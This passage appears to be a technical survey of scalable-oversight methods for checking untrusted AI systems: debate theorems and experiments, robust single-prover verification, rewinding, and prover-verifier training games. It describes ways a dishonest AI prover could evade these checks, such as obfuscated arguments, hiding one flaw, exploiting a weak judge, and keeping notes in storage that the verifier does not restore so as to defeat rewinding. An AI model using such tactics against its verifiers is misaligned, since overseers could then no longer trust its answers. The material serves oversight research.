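| Alice speaks | there is an x with H(q, x) | NP |
| Alice, then Bob | there is an x such that H(q, x, y) for every y | Σ₂P |
| Polynomially many | there is an x₀ such that for every x₁ there is an x₂ … | PSPACE |

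If the debaters make no moves, the judge can answer only the questions it can work out alone. If Alice makes one move, she can supply a solution that is hard to find but easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. If Bob can then reply, Alice needs a statement that the judge will accept whatever Bob says. Each further move adds another reply to account for.

The last row follows from the halving trick. A program with S bits of memory can be in only about 2ˢ states, so if it ever stops, it stops within about 2ˢ steps. Alice claims that the program stops with the answer yes, and she writes down its state at the halfway point. Bob chooses the half he disputes. After about S halvings they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. Each message is about S bits long and there are about S rounds, so the debate has polynomial length. Conversely, a computer can work out who wins by trying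 the possible moves one after another and reusing the same memory, so these debates can decide only problems in PSPACE.

Adi Shamir's theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, shows that one prover and a verifier who tosses coins can decide the same class of problems as debate, PSPACE. But that theorem fails when the computation can query a black box, such as a person's judgement, while the debate theorem still holds. This is the main technical reason for having a second prover.

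Irving and colleagues call their theorem an analogy and don't expect machine learning to reach all of PSPACE. The theorem shows that a judge's weakness need not limit a debate, but it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Most of the later theory is an attempt to remove that assumption.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Alice can quickly make up a false state for the halfway point of an exponentially long program run, but Bob may have to carry out half the run himself to catch the lie. A real AI system couldn't do that, so Alice would win.

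*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents protocols in which an honest debater doing only polynomial work beats a liar with unlimited computing power. In exchange, the protocols do not cover exponentially long computations. The theorems apply to questions whose complete argument a person could check line by line, given enough time.

The main example is a language model that drafts a long contract. Human judgement determines whether a clause matches what the client wants, and it is treated as an oracle, a source of answers that the parties can consult but not inspect. The debaters predict the oracle's answers from what they learned in training. Only the judge's questions go to real people and take up their time.

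In the simplest protocol, Alice writes out every step of the argument. Bob names one step he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. For an argument of T steps, the honest debater's work grows roughly as T log T, while the number of human judgements stays constant. That number also stays constant if Alice has to come up with the plan herself, as long as she can justify it in writing.

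Brown-Cohen and colleagues also allow for inconsistency in human judgement. For example, in a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, Alice might leave out one study because of a flaw in its method and claim that three quarters of raters would agree about the flaw. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks a sample of raters, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to three quarters.

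Alice could misstate every probability slightly. An error of 1/T in each of T steps is too small to detect at any one step, but together such errors can reverse the conclusion. The theorem therefore requires a limit K on how sensitive the computation is, meaning that if no probability moves by more than δ, the final probability moves by at most Kδ. The judge then needs on the order of K² human answers. If K stays constant as arguments get longer, so does the number of answers needed. In the worst case, K grows in proportion to T and debate saves no human time.

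The judge may also need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a circuit of s logic gates computes the answer, the judge needs to inspect only log₂ s + 3 bits. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob points to a faulty one. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂ s bits, and then three more bits, which are the gate's output and its two inputs. A circuit of 1,024 gates needs 13 bits and one of about a million needs 23. No protocol can do much better. Each bit can affect where the judge looks next, but a judge who reads at most b bits can still reach at most 2ᵇ different places across all possible debates, so a question that depends on all n bits of its input requires at least log₂ n. However, these debaters again have unlimited computing power, and a count of bits doesn't measure how long a person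 needs to understand the disputed step.

### Obfuscated arguments

Writing out every step takes a lot of work. For a large change to a piece of software, Alice would need documentation that answered every possible criticism in advance. Halving takes much less work because the debaters expand only the part they disagree about. But in 2020 Beth Barnes described a strategy that defeats halving, now known as the obfuscated-arguments problem. A dishonest debater breaks an easy question into hard pieces, chosen so that one is false but neither debater can tell which.

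Her example relies on the difficulty of factoring, as does much of cryptography, including RSA encryption. The number x is the product of two large random primes. A fast test shows that x isn't prime but doesn't reveal its factors, and nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Alice claims that x is prime. She divides all the numbers that could be its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor.

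Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false but can't tell which, so he guesses, and is probably wrong. Alice divides the chosen range into ten again, and they continue until the judge tests a single number. That number almost certainly doesn't divide x, so Alice wins with a lie that both debaters could have exposed by running the fast test. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, note that arguments of this kind also appeared unprompted in early experiments.

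### Prover-estimator debate

Their remedy is to have Bob say how likely each claim is to be true, instead of having to find the false one. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right, she gains the size of his error, and if she is wrong, she loses it.

In the prime example, Bob says that x is certainly not prime, that exactly one of the ten claims is false, and that it is equally likely to be any of them. Each claim is then true with probability 0.9. Suppose Alice picks a range at random and says that 0.9 is too low. Nine times out of ten the claim is true and she gains 0.1. Once in ten times it is false and she loses 0.9. On average she gets

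0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.

Alice also gains nothing on average by saying "too high". She could gain only if she knew where the factor is, but Bob may use any strategy that runs Alice's as a subroutine, so he could then find the factor too.

The full protocol repeats this over d rounds. In each round, Alice splits the chosen claim into q smaller ones, and Bob's new probabilities must be consistent with his earlier estimate. A human judges only at the end. The rewards grow each round, so an honest Alice can make up for earlier losses when Bob contradicts himself or the judge.

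The proof that a dishonest Alice can't profit combines cryptography with online algorithms. As in the definition of secure encryption, Bob's estimates only need to be ones that his opponent can't tell from the truth. To show that such a Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues start from one who considers every combination of answers equally likely. Whenever Alice could use some test to distinguish his estimates from the truth by more than a margin δ, they adjust the estimates to remove the difference. A regret bound shows that the process must end after roughly 2^q/δ² adjustments, so Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice when q is small. Nobody can run this procedure in practice, because each adjustment uses the true answers, so training would have to find a good Bob in some other way.

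This protection also makes it harder for an honest Alice to expose a lying Bob. Suppose that x is prime, and Bob lies by giving the same estimates as before. Alice knows that all ten claims are true, but she can gain at most 0.1, by saying that 0.9 is too low, even though Bob was completely wrong about x. If he repeats the trick through six rounds of splitting, his remaining error is one in a million, and detecting it in training might take roughly a million debates.

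The theorem therefore assumes that Alice has a stable argument. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most an ε chance of coming out wrong, the conclusion has at most a ρε chance of coming out wrong. The argument about x has ρ = 10, because an error in any of its ten claims overturns it. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, removing that majority would require reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. With d rounds, roughly ρᵈ debates are enough for a useful training signal. For six rounds, that is 4,096 debates when ρ = 4, compared with a million when ρ = 10.

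A dishonest Alice gains nothing from an unstable argument. But the protocol rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments, even if both debaters know the claims are true. Many mathematical proofs may be unstable, since one wrong line can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using proof-checking software for mathematical claims and debate for conclusions that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

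The guarantee is also weaker than the usual one in cryptography because it is an average over questions. The payoffs push Alice towards answering most questions correctly, but the judge is not guaranteed to identify the right side every time. The main theorem in the original preprint was wrong because the preprint defined stability by conditional probabilities. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and corrected it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

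### Experiments from 2018 to 2024

Irving and colleagues tested debate on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network that received only a few pixels of each image. It identified the digit 59.4% of the time from six randomly chosen pixels and 48.2% of the time from four. In the debates, one program argued for the correct digit and another for a false one. Both had access to the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel at a time to the judge. The honest program counted as the winner only if it could beat all nine possible false answers.

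Under these rules, which made the liar name its false digit at the start, the judge reached 88.9% accuracy with six pixels and 85.2% with four. When the liar could change that answer during the game, accuracy fell to 74.4% and 59.7%, respectively. This supports the theoretical point that debates can be short only because each side has committed to a position. But the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel, and they chose their moves by searching ahead with full access to the judge, so the result shows little about arguments in words.

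Debates in words came later, using text that the debaters could read but the judge could not. In 2023, Michael and colleagues compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Human judges did better with debate, and many of their mistakes under consultancy happened because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence, according to *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026). Khan, Hughes and colleagues found in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker judges, and that making the debaters more persuasive helped further.

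When debaters can read a passage hidden from the judge, debate has an advantage that may have nothing to do with reasoning, since a debater can win by quoting the decisive sentence. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the consultant was randomly assigned an answer to defend. This comparison is easy for debate to win, because the consultant argues for a wrong answer half the time. When the debaters had no hidden information, debate didn't consistently beat a judge who answered the question alone.

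### Experiments in 2025 and 2026

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) removed both of these advantages. The judge sees the whole problem and the proposed answer, and no model has to defend an answer it rejects. A stronger model proposes a solution and argues for it, a critic agrees or disagrees, and the judge, a weaker model, decides whether the solution is correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with known answers. The score, macro-F1, averages how well the judge recognises correct and incorrect solutions, so a judge that approves everything scores badly.

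| Task | Debaters | Judge | Solved alone (debater / judge) | Gain over consultancy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 74% / 65% | +14.0 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 68% / 59% | +1.4 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65% / 52% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 63% / 13% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 61% / 29% | +15.7 |

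The two small differences could be due to chance. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge approved fewer wrong solutions and rejected almost no additional correct ones. That is valuable in training, because approving a wrong solution rewards the model for bad work.

The gap in general ability between judge and debaters doesn't predict whether debate helps. Qwen3-4B was further behind its debaters than Qwen3.5-35B was, and debate didn't help it. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate helps only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checks the critic's claims. In the two pairings without gains, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge relied on the critic's claims and checked less. The researchers warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule.

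Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, and almost all the benefit came from one criticism of the answer. That amounts to a debate of about two moves, while the PSPACE theorem gets its power from a long series of them. The experiment therefore supports using an independent critic but gives no evidence for the deeper recursive debates that the theorems describe.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, October 2026) found that debate improved people's accuracy more than that of most AI judges. Its five experiments involved 507 people. The questions covered ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as "mirror life", and each question had one true and one false answer. The researchers asked for each participant's opinion beforehand and arranged for about half to start from a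 false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

| Judges and method | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One person, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Several people, weighted vote after a debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 78.9% |

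The improvement for people is statistically significant (p = 0.028), and consultancy produced no improvement. But 57.6% is still a poor result when guessing would get half the questions right. Carro and colleagues also say that the benefit carried over to related questions the debate hadn't covered, where accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but with a p-value of 1.0 that rise could easily be chance.

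Among language models, GPT-5.2 gained and Claude Sonnet 4 seemed to lose, although the loss fell just short of statistical significance. Most other models had no comparable gain, and adding more AI judges didn't help. In panels of copies of one model, judges in the minority abandoned an initially right answer more often than they corrected an initially wrong one. These results count against plans to save human time by using weaker AI judges.

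All these studies tested how debate affects a judge's decisions. The 2018 proposal was to train the debaters on those decisions, which researchers have only begun to try. Carro and colleagues describe the main results. Arnesen and colleagues reported in 2024 that training debaters against each other made judges more accurate. Wells and colleagues found in 2026 that training with a weaker AI judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The same year, another paper by Kenton and colleagues gave the first evidence that debate training reduces reward hacking compared with ordinary training on ratings from an AI system. Reward hacking is when a model scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

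Debate also seems to get less reliable as the difference in strength grows. Engels and colleagues compared four oversight games in 2025. Elasky and colleagues report that debate had the highest success rate at a given difference in strength. But success fell in all four games as the supervised system became stronger.

### Whether one debater has to be honest

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) object that debate needs two equally able systems with the right incentives, and needs one of them to tell the truth. They find the assumption of truthfulness particularly worrying.

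The theorems prove that an honest strategy wins whatever the opponent does, rather than assuming that a truthful debater exists. Irving and colleagues expect training to find that strategy because it wins, just as a program trained to win at Go learns good moves. Doubly-efficient debate also partly answers the complaint about abilities, because its honest debater beats an opponent with unlimited computing power whenever a complete written argument exists.

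But this only moves the assumption into training, where it is much harder to prove anything. Training has to get close to optimal play, and the judge has to be good enough that honesty is the optimal strategy. Irving and colleagues worried from the start that people might believe whatever they want to hear, and the debaters that learned to exploit their AI judge show the same danger. Two copies of one model will also share many of its mistakes. If neither copy can detect that an answer is false, competition between them won't expose the error.

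Most of the experiments can't settle the matter because the researchers assigned one debater to the true answer, as Carro and colleagues did, and Irving and colleagues in the MNIST test. Such a test shows only whether truth has an advantage once somebody argues for it. Elasky and colleagues let the critic choose its own side, and debate helped in three of five pairings. Chen and colleagues' objection is therefore a fair criticism of the evidence so far, although it overstates what the theorems require.

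### Whether there is a formal statement to verify

Aaronson recalls that debate was the direction that most excited OpenAI's alignment team when it recruited him in 2022. The team wanted to know whether theorems such as IP = PSPACE could show how a weak verifier might force a powerful AI system to tell the truth. Aaronson objected that nobody can state "this AI will be nice" as mathematics. His objection rules out applying IP = PSPACE directly, because the theorem requires a full definition of the computation being verified.

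The debate theorems don't require a definition of goodness. In the contract example, the claim under debate is that a careful person who checked every step would approve the contract, and people answer the questions about individual steps. This replaces the definition with a procedure for judging goodness. It is a real advance on Aaronson's problem, and he doesn't give debate enough credit for it in his remark.

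Much work remains, because the procedure still has to break the question into steps and people still have to judge those steps correctly. Researchers already know the steps for a review of caffeine studies. But nobody has written an argument, with steps a person could check even with unlimited time, that an AI system will keep doing what its users want in new situations. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that powerful systems may reach conclusions for which no argument of manageable length exists, and they leave this case open.

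They also leave open what happens when human judgement is consistently wrong on some questions. Random disagreement among raters does little harm, because the judge can consult more raters. But if nearly all raters make the same mistake, asking more of them only confirms it, and a debater can steer the dispute towards that question. Carro and colleagues cite theoretical work from 2026 by Voudouris and colleagues, who show that such errors can let a dishonest debater win and suggest that more diverse juries might help.

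Researchers can measure these errors when they already know the right answers, as Elasky and colleagues did with programs and puzzles. They hypothesize that their findings would carry over to fuzzier questions. Aaronson's example is the hardest kind to check, because a judge who wrongly accepts "this AI will do what I want" may not learn of the mistake until people already rely on the system.

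## Checking one untrusted AI system without an opponent

Debate relies on an opponent to help catch false claims. Without one, the verifier has to catch them by questioning the system that made them. The theorem IP = PSPACE covers this kind of questioning with a single prover, but not when the computation depends on a person's judgement.

### Why IP = PSPACE does not relativise

A theorem relativises if it stays true when all parties may consult any oracle. IP = PSPACE does not relativise, because its proof turns the computation into algebra. "x AND y" becomes x·y, "NOT x" becomes 1 − x, and the verifier evaluates the resulting polynomial at random numbers other than 0 and 1, which almost always exposes a false claim. This method does not work for a judgement such as "a careful lawyer would accept this clause", because the judgement has no formula and a lawyer cannot judge a clause whose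 first bit is 37. A debate needs no algebra, because the debaters narrow their dispute to one real question that a person can answer.

Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of UK AISI concluded in June 2025 that "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize", a statement Chen and colleagues quote.

No method with a single prover can fully meet that demand. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) studied computations that use a random oracle, which gives each question a fixed but randomly chosen answer. They proved that no prover can convince a verifier about every such computation if the verifier does much less work than the computation itself. This holds even if the prover and verifier can exchange messages, and even if the method only has to withstand provers with limited computing power.

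Suppose a computation puts 1,000 unrelated yes-or-no questions to the oracle and outputs whether the number of yeses is odd. A single false answer reverses the output, and the other 999 answers don't help identify it. A verifier who checks 500 answers at random still misses the false one half the time. In a debate, the opponent would point to the false answer and the verifier would check only that one.

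### Computations that tolerate some false answers

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result by excluding computations like this one. They describe a task as a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates, plus oracle gates that query the oracle. The circuit is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. For example, suppose 700 of 1,000 raters approve an answer and the output is whether more than half approve. Reversing the output would require changing 200 votes, so the computation is robust to changes in up to 199 votes, or 19.9%.

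Now suppose that a prover claims a false output and lists the oracle answers that are supposed to lead to it. By robustness, more than a fraction ε of the list must be false, so the verifier can catch the prover by checking a random sample. If at least 5% of the answers are false, each check misses with probability at most 0.95, and 59 checks all miss with probability at most

0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.0485,

which is just under 5%. The calculation doesn't involve the length of the list, so 59 checks are enough for a thousand answers or a billion.

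| Share of answers that must be false | Checks to miss less than 5% of the time | Checks to miss less than once in two trillion |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 9 | 80 |
| 5% | 59 | 555 |
| 1% | 299 | 2,828 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 28,405 |

The calculation holds only if the listed answers lead to the claimed output and the prover cannot change the list after learning which answers the verifier will check.

Classical proof systems can handle the first condition. Replacing the oracle gates with listed answers leaves an ordinary circuit with nothing hidden in it. The verifier then uses an interactive proof of proximity, a protocol in which it reads only a few entries of a long list and rejects any list that is far from every valid one.

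The second condition is harder to meet because the prover keeps the list. The verifier doesn't have time to read all of it, so it requests individual entries. This is safe if no question depends on an earlier answer. The verifier puts the question in each entry to the oracle itself, and the prover has to prove that the circuit generates that question. Any entry that passes both checks matches the true list. A cheating prover can either give a false entry, which the verifier detects using the oracle, or give only true entries, which don't support the false output.

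### Holding the prover to one list

In many tasks, later questions depend on earlier answers. Someone reviewing a contract might ask whether clause 12 binds the client, then choose the next questions based on the answer. A prover can therefore change which later questions are correct by misstating a few early answers. It may have several slightly false lists to choose from, and could pick one after seeing which entries the verifier requests.

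To prevent this, Chen and colleagues make the prover send a checksum of the list at the start. Suppose the list has seven answers, 1 0 1 1 0 0 1, and the checksum consists of the number of ones and the sum of their positions, here 4 and 15. To falsify the second answer, the prover would have to send 5 and 17, and to falsify the fifth, 5 and 20. No two lists with at most one changed answer have the same checksum, so the checksum commits the prover to one of these lists. The actual protocol uses Reed–Solomon error-correcting codes to do the same for lists with many changes.

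A circuit may have several levels of questions, each depending on answers from the levels below. The verifier starts at the output and works down, checking at each level that the entries it has seen follow from the level below and that the lists match their checksums. The questions at the bottom level depend only on the input, which the verifier has.

These checksums hold even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but they are long. Chen and colleagues also give a shorter version based on a hash tree. A hash function turns data of any length into a short string, and a good one makes it infeasible to find two inputs with the same result. The prover hashes its answers in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one short string is left, which it sends to the verifier. For 1,048,576 answers this takes 20 levels, and the prover can later reveal any one answer along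 with the 20 hashes that connect it to the string. To change an answer, it would have to find two inputs with the same hash. The prover also uses Joe Kilian's 1992 method to show that it has a list of answers that matches the string and leads to the claimed output.

In the table below, ℓ is the number of oracle questions, d the number of levels, D the depth of the circuit and n the length of the input. The first two protocols accept a false claim with probability at most 2^(−σ). One run of the hash-tree protocol accepts a false claim with probability up to 1/2, so the verifier has to repeat it. The table leaves out constant and logarithmic factors and applies when each question is short.

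| Protocol | Secure against | Questions to the oracle | Verifier's time | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions known in advance | any prover | σ/ε | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | D |
| Later questions depend on answers, checksums | any prover | σd/ε | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) | dD |
| Later questions depend on answers, hash tree | provers with limited computing power | 1/ε | 1/ε + n | constant |

The term εℓD limits how much computing the first two protocols can save. With a million questions, 5% robustness and a depth of 100, it comes to five million steps, although a person has to answer only a few hundred questions. These protocols therefore save much more human judgement than computing.

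### Oracles with algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility result in another way, which works even if the output depends on every answer. They assume that the oracle is a polynomial of low degree. Two different polynomials of degree k can agree on at most k points, so they differ at almost every point.

The prover commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is the computation's i-th question to the oracle and F(i) is the claimed answer. The verifier picks a random number u from a huge finite set, asks the prover for G(u) and F(u), and asks the oracle only G(u). If even one claimed answer is false, F differs from the correct polynomial, and F(u) will almost certainly differ from the oracle's answer. With a million questions and an oracle of degree 100, F and the correct polynomial could agree on at most about 10⁸ points, out of roughly 3 × 10³⁸ if numbers are 128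 bits long.

G(u) almost never corresponds to a real question, just as 37 is neither true nor false, so no human expert could answer it. Databases are more promising. Any database can be extended to a low-degree polynomial, but the polynomial's value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so somebody the verifier trusts would have to process the whole database to supply it. Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. For human judgement, robustness is the more useful assumption at present.

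### Restoring a saved state

A developer can save an AI model's state and later restore it, which nobody can do with a person. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) use this ability in place of checksums and hash trees. They call the result a rewindable interactive proof.

Suppose that only 300 of 1,000 raters approve an answer and the prover claims that most of them do. Its list must then contain at least 201 false yeses. In an ordinary conversation, the prover could give true entries whenever the verifier seems to be comparing them with the raters, and false ones whenever the verifier seems to be checking the total. The verifier prevents this by saving the prover's state once the list is supposed to be final, and restoring that state before each new request. If it asks for entry 17 and then entry 203, each reply can depend only on the saved state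 and the entry number, not on which entries the verifier has already requested or why. The replies therefore amount to one fixed list, even if the prover never wrote one down.

The full protocol has three steps, and the verifier restores the prover before each read:

1. The prover runs the computation and records every oracle answer and the value of every gate. It encodes this record with an error-correcting code, so that the encodings of two different records differ in many places.
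2. The verifier reads a few places to check that the encoding is close to that of a record that follows the circuit's rules and ends in the claimed output. This step takes the recorded oracle answers for granted.
3. The verifier picks oracle gates at random, recovers the question and recorded answer at each with the prover's help, and puts the questions to the real oracle.

For 5% robustness, one run needs 36 gates in the last step. A false claim survives one run with probability at most 1/3, so the probability that it survives 26 runs is below one in a trillion. These bounds hold even if the prover has unlimited computing power.

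The main theorem covers a circuit with S gates, n input bits and m output bits. The prover's work grows in proportion to n + m + S, plus a smaller term for answering the verifier. The verifier's work grows roughly as n + m + 1/ε, and it asks the oracle on the order of 1/ε questions. Unlike in the checksum protocol, the verifier's time doesn't depend on the circuit's depth or on how many oracle questions it contains. However, the verifier first has to read the whole circuit once, because two circuits that differ in a single gate can give different outputs. Reading it is worthwhile only if the developer will use the same circuit on many inputs.

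Instead of restoring a model's earlier states, the verifier could question two copies of the model that can't communicate. One copy would answer all the verifier's requests, and the other would answer one of the same requests, chosen at random, to check that their answers match. But this standard method divides the chance of catching a cheating model by the number of requests. With 100 requests, a model that the rewinding verifier would almost always catch might escape 99% of the time.

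Guan and colleagues say another advantage of their method is that it needs no cryptographic assumptions. They cite recent preprints, still under review, in which AI systems claim to refute the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how hard some search problems are. Another builds on this claim to attack elliptic-curve cryptography. Neither claim is directly about hash functions, but they show why someone might not want to supervise a powerful AI system with a method that fails if the system discovers a new algorithm.

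### Tests on handwritten digits and hash functions

Guan and colleagues tested the protocol with the kind of judge Irving and colleagues used for debate, a small network that receives six pixels of a handwritten digit. The circuit queries this judge on many views of the same image and outputs whether more than half of the answers favour a given digit. For the 50 images tested, reversing the result would typically have required changing 30% to 32% of the judge's answers. The table gives medians and expresses times as multiples of the time needed to evaluate the circuit directly.

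| Oracle gates | Verifier's questions | Direct evaluation | Verifier's time | Prover's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.064 µs | 6,976× | 4,809× |
| 16,384 | 75 | 3.73 µs | 172× | 237× |
| 1,048,576 | 76 | 238 µs | 3.97× | 64.8× |
| 16,777,216 | 78 | 3.83 ms | 0.39× | 59.2× |
| 67,108,864 | 80 | 15.5 ms | 0.12× | 58.8× |

The number of questions stays close to 76 because it depends only on robustness and the permitted error, as in the sampling calculation. At the largest size, the verifier asks 840,000 times fewer questions than direct evaluation of the circuit requires, but it becomes faster than direct evaluation only at about seven million gates. The researchers had computed the judge's answers beforehand, so each one took a fraction of a nanosecond to look up. If each answer came from a person or a large model, the protocol would save time at a much smaller size.

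These results are weaker than they look, as the paper's limitations section explains. A verifier who wants to know what most views favour can sample about 76 of them without using the prover. The protocol becomes useful only when the circuit processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, and the test circuits do neither. Guan and colleagues also selected images on which the judge's majority was correct and at least 12.5% robust, so the experiment doesn't measure how common robustness is. They report results only for honest provers, so the only evidence that the protocol protects against cheating is the mathematical proof.

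The other experiment compared rewinding with Flock, a state-of-the-art proof system that holds the prover to its claims with hash functions. The task was to prove many evaluations of the standard hash function BLAKE3, with no oracle. The rewinding prover was 1.8 to 2.1 times faster, and on the largest task it took 10.6 seconds, compared with 19.8 for Flock.

Part of the gain comes from leaving out the hashing, and part from a lower security target. A prover using Flock can work offline and retry until a false proof passes, so Flock aims for about 128 bits of security. A rewound prover gets one attempt, during a live exchange with the verifier, so Guan and colleagues accepted an error probability of about one in a trillion. That is reasonable if a developer runs the prover on its own machines, but it means the two systems weren't doing exactly the same job.

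### Whether real tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues argue that robustness is natural when the oracle is human judgement, because people make mistakes and an output that a few wrong answers could reverse wouldn't mean much. The argument is convincing for averages and votes, but many safety questions are about whether there is a problem anywhere, and then a single answer can change the output.

Their main example, the long contract that a language model drafts, is of this kind. If one of the contract's 1,000 clauses is bad, a single false answer turns "reject" into "accept", so the verifier can't do better than checking all 1,000. Guan and colleagues use the example of deciding from hundreds of pages of records which laws a company has broken. The conclusion is robust if the evidence appears on every third page, but not if it appears in only one email.

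Chen and colleagues suggest that redundancy could make many tasks robust, for instance by asking several people each question and taking the majority answer. Majority voting works against random mistakes but not against a prover that chooses where to lie. With five people per clause, a prover has to falsify only three of the 5,000 answers, all about the bad clause. That is 0.06% of the answers, compared with 0.1% without redundancy, so by this measure the task becomes slightly less robust. A better design would have to make one bad clause affect the answers to a large share of the questions. Chen and colleagues leave it as an open problem to turn their intuition about redundancy into a theorem.

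A verifier also has to know how robust the task is. Guan and colleagues could calculate this exactly because they had every vote. A verifier who sees only 76 answers to a complicated task would have to justify an estimate some other way, and the guarantee no longer holds if that estimate is too high.

Prover-estimator debate has a related weakness, since it rejects true claims that have only unstable arguments. But simpler forms of debate handle the contract easily if the opponent can find the bad clause. Without an opponent, we therefore lose the cases where a single well-hidden flaw matters most. This is a serious loss, because a system with harmful goals would have good reason to hide exactly one flaw.

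### Writing the task as a circuit

Both papers assume that the verifier has a complete description of the computation and lacks only the computing power to run it. That is realistic for a task such as "ask these 10,000 questions about the records and combine the answers this way", but nobody has such a description for a plan to run a company or a new piece of alignment research. Using the AI model itself as the circuit wouldn't help, because a proof would then show only that the model was run correctly, not that its output is good.

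Chen and colleagues list the case where the verifier has no description of the task as an open problem. This is close to Aaronson's complaint that nobody has a formal statement to verify. As in debate, people's answers replace part of the missing definition, and the protocol can't detect a mistake that most experts share. Neither paper trains a language model to act as the prover, although researchers have done this with self-proving models for tasks that already have proofs.

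### Memory outside the saved state

The guarantee for rewinding holds only if restoring the prover erases everything it has learned since the save. Guan and colleagues warn that the guarantee fails if a cheating prover can use storage that the verifier doesn't restore. For example, a model that can write to a file could note that the verifier has asked for entry 17. After being restored, the model could read the note and adapt its next answer, which rewinding was meant to prevent. A log on another server or a message to a second copy of the model would also work. Even a clock could help the model, because it would show that time had passed since the save.

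The snapshot must also include the source of any random choices the model makes. Restoring a snapshot is manageable for a model that only reads and writes text on a sealed machine. It is much harder for an agent that browses the web, runs programs and works with other agents, since a developer would have to restore or cut off everything the agent can reach. The theorem also leaves out the work of saving and restoring. The protocol restores the model before every read, and for a large model each restore means copying its working state.

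A developer with enough storage could avoid rewinding by making the model write its encoded record to a disk it can't alter afterwards. The verifier would then read the entries it needs directly from the disk. This loses some of the speed, because the model has to compute and write the whole encoding, but a model that remembers earlier requests can no longer change its answers.

Rewinding also requires control of the machine running the model, which a developer has for its own models. A regulator or customer who reaches the model over the internet has no such control and can't tell whether the company restored the saved state. They would need the company to use trusted hardware, or they would need to use hash trees instead and accept the cryptographic assumptions.

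## Training models to give answers that a weaker checker can verify

The theorems about checksums and rewinding assume a prover that can follow the protocol. A neural network has to learn to do so in training, and if nobody can write a checker for the task by hand, a second network has to learn to verify the answers. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) formulated this training problem as a game that most later work builds on.

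In a prover-verifier game, the prover network receives a question x whose right answer y is yes or no, and sends a message z. The verifier network reads the message, looks at as much of the question as it can handle, and gives a probability for each answer. Training then reduces two losses:

verifier's loss = −log P(verifier answers y)
prover's loss = −log P(verifier answers "yes")

The prover therefore always argues for "yes". A clear message helps both networks when "yes" is right, but when it is wrong, the prover gains only by misleading the verifier. The hope is that the verifier learns to rely on messages only to the extent that it can check them.

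### Why the verifier has to commit first

Whether this works depends on which network commits to its strategy first. Suppose half the right answers are "yes" and the prover commits first. If its messages are informative, the verifier learns to use them and might give "yes" a probability of 0.99 when that is the right answer and 0.01 when it is not. The prover's average loss is then (0.01 + 4.61)/2 = 2.31. If the prover instead sends the same meaningless message every time, the verifier can do no better than give "yes" a probability of 0.5, which lowers the prover's loss to 0.69, so a prover that commits first does best by sending uninformative messages.

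Now suppose the verifier commits first, to a rule such as "answer yes only if there is a red plus at the place the prover names". The prover's best reply is to name the location of a red plus if there is one. If there isn't, no message will get the verifier to answer yes.

| Order of play | Is every equilibrium a complete and sound proof system? | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier, then prover; the question comes after the verifier's choice | Yes | Nothing |
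| Both at once, then the question | No | The verifier ignores the messages and the prover sends noise |
| Prover, then verifier, then the question | No | The prover withholds all information |
| The question comes before the verifier's choice | No | The verifier picks a fixed answer and never learns to check |

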